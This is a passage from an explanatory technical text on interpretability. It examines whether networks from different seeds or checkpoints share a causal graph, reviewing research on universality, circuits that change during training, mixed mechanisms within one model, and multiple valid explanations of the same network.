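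An analyst who can do ten training runs with different seeds could combine two of these sources. One pooled search would use the last checkpoints of the ten runs as its datasets, and another would use the checkpoints from halfway through training. Differences between the two graphs would point to connections that formed or disappeared during training. Leaving out one seed at a time would test whether the graph also fits a run that wasn't used in the search, which is impossible with checkpoints from a single run.

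## Where one common graph fails for neural networks

Pooling checkpoints or seeds makes sense only if the networks share a graph. In interpretability, this assumption is a form of the universality hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Strong universality means that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. In weak universality, the networks share underlying principles, but each implements them with its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

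If the strong version is true, the variables in a pooled search can be individual components, such as attention heads. If only the weak version is true, a common graph can exist only over more abstract variables, such as the role a component plays. The evidence mostly favours the weak version, and some of it makes even an abstract common graph doubtful.

### Components change during training while roles persist

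Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of the Pythia language models, which have 154 public checkpoints each. They analysed circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. For each of four simple tasks, they searched every checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

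One task was indirect object identification, the example about John and Mary. In its circuit, some heads first detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads use this to direct the name-mover heads to the other name, which the name movers copy to the output. Copy suppression heads also help by lowering the score of the repeated name.

Different heads filled these roles at different points in training. In Pythia-160M, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11". The main successor head was in layer 5 until late in training, when it lost this function and a head in layer 11 took over. The model's performance stayed roughly constant, possibly because of self-repair.

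Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too by measuring each step of the circuit. They disrupted one group of heads' influence on the next group and measured the effect on the model's answer. They then divided this by the effect of disrupting everything that could influence the next group. The ratio was above 70% for the name movers and copy suppressors and generally above 50% for the other steps, and it didn't shift dramatically when heads changed roles. Larger models gave similar results, although Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the others used.

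This is good evidence for a common graph over roles, but the test has limits. Tigges and colleagues assigned heads to roles at each checkpoint based on how the heads behaved, and they tested only checkpoints where every role was filled. With a score of 50%, other components could also supply half the effect. Tigges and colleagues warn that results may differ on harder tasks, which more algorithms can solve.

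A graph over individual heads would be misleading. The head in layer 4 was a name mover for about 12 of the 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, or 8%. With 1,000 prompts per checkpoint, that is long enough for IMaGES to include an edge from this head to the answer, if the correlation between them was 0.5 during that time. IMaGES would also include edges from other heads that were name movers for a similar time. The graph could then show several name movers working at the same time when they had worked one after another.

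Using one column per role avoids this. At each checkpoint, the analyst identifies the name movers and adds up their effects on the answer. But merging heads can lose the directions that layer order provides. Suppose another role stays in layer 8 throughout training. While the successor role is in layer 5, it can influence the role in layer 8. After the successor role moves to layer 11, any influence has to run the other way, so no single arrow between the two roles can be right for the whole run.

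*Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) suggests that a network's causal structure settles once it has learned its task. Marrow and colleagues fed random noise into each layer of very small networks and measured how much information about the noise reached the next layer. This amount changed most while the network's error was falling fastest, and was generally flat once the network had fitted the data. However, the measure is a total for the whole layer, so it would stay the same if two units exchanged roles. It could therefore miss the kind of replacement that happened in Pythia.

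Tigges and colleagues measured replacement more directly, by comparing each circuit's components with those at earlier checkpoints. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable. But in the task of choosing "he" or "she", the components could still change significantly late in training.

### Networks that solve the same task differently

Small networks trained on modular addition are a common test of universality, because researchers can work out most of what they compute. Modular addition works like a clock face. With 12 hours, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe two algorithms for it, both of which begin by placing the numbers around a circle:

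- **The clock** adds the two angles. For 10 + 3, 300° + 90° = 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.
- **The pizza** averages the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°.

For inputs a and b, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c the scores

clock: cos(w(a + b − c)), pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)),

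where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 10 and 11, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint has no angle. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently. In a causal graph, the pizza has an edge from the distance between the inputs to the score of the correct answer, and the clock does not.

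Zhong and colleagues trained transformers on addition with 59 numbers. They measured how much the correct answer's score depended on the distance between the two inputs, from 0 for complete dependence to 1 for none. The measure was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for a standard transformer. When each input's position on the circles changed slightly, the constant-attention network's responses to the two inputs were 99% similar, as expected for the pizza algorithm, compared with 33% for the standard transformer.

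When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width, the algorithm that networks tended to learn changed at a fairly clear boundary. The algorithm therefore depends mainly on the architecture, although they report that the seed can matter too. This makes it safer to pool networks that share an architecture than networks with different ones.

Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. By contrast, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including theirs. Zhong and colleagues used a strict cutoff, which may have excluded some imperfect circles. But they also show networks whose numbers lie along a line or a more complex curve, so the regularity has real exceptions.

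Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they trained hundreds of networks and also examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by circle and recorded the input to each group for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. In both networks, the pairs formed a flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. Neurons in both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle.

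If this is right, the edge from distance also exists in clock networks, which is compatible with the figures from Zhong and colleagues. A score of 0.85 means distance could account for up to 28% of the variance in the correct answer's score, compared with up to 97% in the pizza network. The networks would then share an edge and differ only in its strength, which the common-graph assumption allows.

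The networks' different responses to small changes are separate evidence, and the disc doesn't account for them. No real input produces those changes, so two networks can agree on all 3,481 pairs and still respond differently to the changes. So the two networks could have the same graph on ordinary data but behave differently under interventions.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also use a broad definition of "the same". One of their architectures receives the two numbers side by side, without adding or averaging them, and its neurons form a doughnut-shaped surface that needs four dimensions. They count this as the same family because flattening the surface gives the disc. But the number of dimensions affects how many variables the table needs for a graph search.

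### The same algorithm with different features

Chughtai and colleagues studied a wider set of tasks, in which networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as two reorderings of five objects carried out one after the other. A group has several representations, which are ways of writing its elements as matrices so that multiplying two matrices combines the corresponding elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and reads the answer from the product. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each representation corresponds to one circle.

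Their main network learned the 120 reorderings of five objects. Two representations explained 85% of the variance in its outputs, and keeping only that part of the outputs reduced the error on new examples by 70%. The network learned one representation by about epoch 250 and the other around epoch 50,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Chughtai and colleagues report that networks consistently used this algorithm, but that the choice of representations, their number and the order of learning varied with the seed and the training settings. They therefore found strong evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. Because the order varies, networks trained from two different seeds can look different at the same epoch even if they would end up alike.

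McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, help explain why the choice of circles is so free. Every circle gives the correct answer its highest score, while the scores of wrong answers vary from circle to circle. Adding the scores from a few circles therefore puts the correct answer ahead, whichever circles are used. According to their theorem, the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. With 59 numbers, six random circles are enough for a 95% chance that the correct answer leads every other by at least 10% of its own score.

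There are 29 possible circles for 59 numbers. If each network used six at random, two networks would share 1.2 on average, and about one pair in 475,000 would use the same six. Each circle would appear in about a fifth of the networks, and an edge can enter the IMaGES graph by appearing in far fewer. A search over 20 seeds with one column per circle would therefore show nearly all 29 routes from the inputs to the answer, although each network has six.

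The choice is not always random. When McCracken and colleagues used 66 numbers, all the architectures tended to learn circles whose frequency divides 66 exactly. But for a prime number such as 59, there are no such circles.

McCracken and colleagues also describe a way to compare different circles by renumbering the inputs. A neuron might follow cos(2π · 17x/59), which goes through 17 cycles as x runs from 0 to 58. If each x is relabelled as the remainder of 17x divided by 59, the neuron goes through one cycle. After renumbering, neurons from clock, pizza and simpler networks looked alike. An analyst could use this to match the strongest circle in each network, then the second strongest, and so on. The common graph would then describe how a typical circle works, even if the networks use different circles.

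Researchers also disagree about the algorithm. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets, not matrix multiplication. A coset is a set of elements that are equivalent in some respect, such as the numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 3. McCracken and colleagues propose a template meant to cover all these findings. In it, neurons respond to sets of similar elements, and the network combines these sets to find the answer.

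The template fitted networks of many sizes and architectures on modular addition, but McCracken and colleagues did not test groups between that simplest case and full reorderings. The template is also too general to determine which circles a network uses, or whether the network adds angles or averages points. A common graph may reveal less about each network as it covers more of them.

### One network with several mechanisms

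A single network may also use different mechanisms for different inputs. Researchers usually test a hypothesis about a mechanism with an interchange intervention. They run the network on two prompts, copy an internal value from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this test on a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One hypothesis was that some layer holds the sum of the first two numbers. If so, copying this sum from 5 + 1 + 7 into 2 + 3 + 4 should change the answer from 9 to 10.

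The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and had fully added them by layer 11. Between those layers, each hypothesis about a partial sum worked for some pairs of prompts and failed for others. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the same layer holds different quantities for different prompts, and they combined several hypotheses by assigning each prompt to one that fits it.

They also tested 64 logical expressions. In one comparison in layer 10, no single hypothesis perfectly fitted more than half the expressions, while a combination of two fitted 75%. Another combination fitted 88%. Part of this gain is automatic, because the procedure starts with the hypothesis that covers the most prompts and can only add to it. Some of the fit may also be luck, because the procedure chooses the groups using the same interventions that it scores.

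Testing the groups on new prompts addresses the second problem. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, link two prompts if copying succeeds in both directions, then look for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. This relaxes the requirement in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) that every pair in a group succeed. They then train a classifier to predict a new prompt's group.

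In one experiment, the model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements, such as one about John filling a cup with beer, and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of the pairs of prompts were linked. The hypothesis worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for those in between. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had found the same pattern by hand in *Mixing mechanisms* (2025).

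The pattern also held for new prompts. Interventions succeeded 90% of the time on prompts that a position-based rule assigned to the well-explained group, and 98% of the time when a classifier based on SAE features made the assignment. The model answered over 98% of the questions correctly, so it must rely on something besides position for the statements in the middle. This is the clearest evidence here that one model mixes mechanisms, because the groups have a simple meaning and predict new cases.

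Other groupings have different explanations. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each of A, B and C is true half the time. One internal value seemed to represent the output, and 78% of the interventions on it succeeded. The successes came mainly from prompts where "A and B" was false, so that the output equalled C. If the value represented only C, 81% of the interventions would succeed, which is close to the observed rate. The network used one mechanism throughout, and the original hypothesis was wrong about which variable the value represented.

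In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represents the language spoken in a city. Only 14% of the interventions succeeded overall, but about 98% succeeded when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. These high rates are weak evidence, because copying the language from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention on an internal value with no influence would also succeed. Li and colleagues conclude that the method failed to isolate language in general.

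When mechanisms differ between prompts, each network's own dataset is a mixture, so keeping the datasets separate doesn't prevent false edges. If both effects in a chain are strong on some prompts and weak on others, every network's data support the same kind of false edge that stacking produced. With enough prompts, IMaGES adds that edge no matter how many networks the analyst includes.

A mixture can also produce a graph that is wrong for every prompt. Suppose a feature Y depends only on X for half the prompts and only on Z for the other half. With enough data, the search returns X → Y ← Z, which suggests that Y combines X and Z.

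### Several explanations that fit one network

In the cases so far, the networks or prompts really differ. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that even one fixed network on one task can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own.

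Each of these circuits also had many interpretations, 536 on average. For example, suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so that its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if values of 1 and 2 count as "true", and "A and B" if only 2 does. The neuron's activity alone gives no reason to prefer either interpretation.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places where one or the other passed every interchange intervention. Each algorithm passed in at least one place, so passing every intervention did not identify the algorithm.

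Larger networks had more explanations. The median number found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Networks trained on several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

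These totals overstate the variety, because they count a circuit twice if one version has a harmless extra connection, and count an algorithm twice if it appears in two different sets of neurons. XOR also has only four basic inputs, which rule out few explanations, whereas researchers can test a language model on many more inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear needs to show why.

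The explanations for XOR can differ in their variables as well as their edges, so no CPDAG summarises them. Markov-equivalent graphs differ only in the direction of some arrows, which interventions can settle, but many of the XOR explanations pass every interchange intervention. The order of the layers settles most arrow directions inside a network, but it doesn't determine which neurons belong in the graph or what they represent.

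When more than one explanation fits a network, both agreement and disagreement between networks are harder to interpret. Two identical networks can appear to have different graphs if the analyst chooses a different explanation for each. If the analyst always looks for the same algorithm, two different networks can appear to agree, because that algorithm may fit both of them and many others.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to accept several explanations as long as each can be used to predict and control the network well enough for its purpose. The other is to require more of an explanation, for example that it account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving out any component. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would solve the problem, since an explanation with one extra neuron may still be the right one.

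### What each failure does to a pooled graph

The table compares these failures and suggests a remedy for each.

| Failure | Effect on the pooled graph | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Components replace one another during training | Extra edges, from components that never worked together | Use one column per role |
| A role moves to another layer | No single direction for some edges | Search separately before and after the move |
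| Seeds use the same algorithm with different features | More parallel routes than any network has | Match features by function, then pool |
| Networks use different algorithms | Edges from one algorithm in the graph for all | Group the networks, then pool within each group |
| One network uses different mechanisms for different prompts | False edges in every dataset, or a graph that is wrong for every prompt | Group the prompts, then search each group |
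| Several explanations fit the same network | A graph that depends on the analyst's choices | Choose the variables in advance and repeat the search on one network |

Extra edges can also make it impossible to tell which way some edges point, as they do in stacked data. Layer order prevents this when the variables come from different layers, but test scores and some other data have no such order.

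It is best to deal with the last two failures first, because they can affect every dataset and pooling won't average them out. Repeating the search on one network with different but equally reasonable choices gives a baseline for judging differences between networks, much as splitting a dataset in half gives a baseline for noise.

Grouping prompts by something that the features in the graph influence can create new false edges. For example, suppose X and Z are independent Gaussian features, and the analyst keeps only prompts where their sum is above average. Within that group, their correlation is −0.47. In the experiment with ten statements, the classifier based on SAE features was more accurate than the rule based on position, but position is still the safer way to form groups for a causal search because the experimenter sets it before the model runs.
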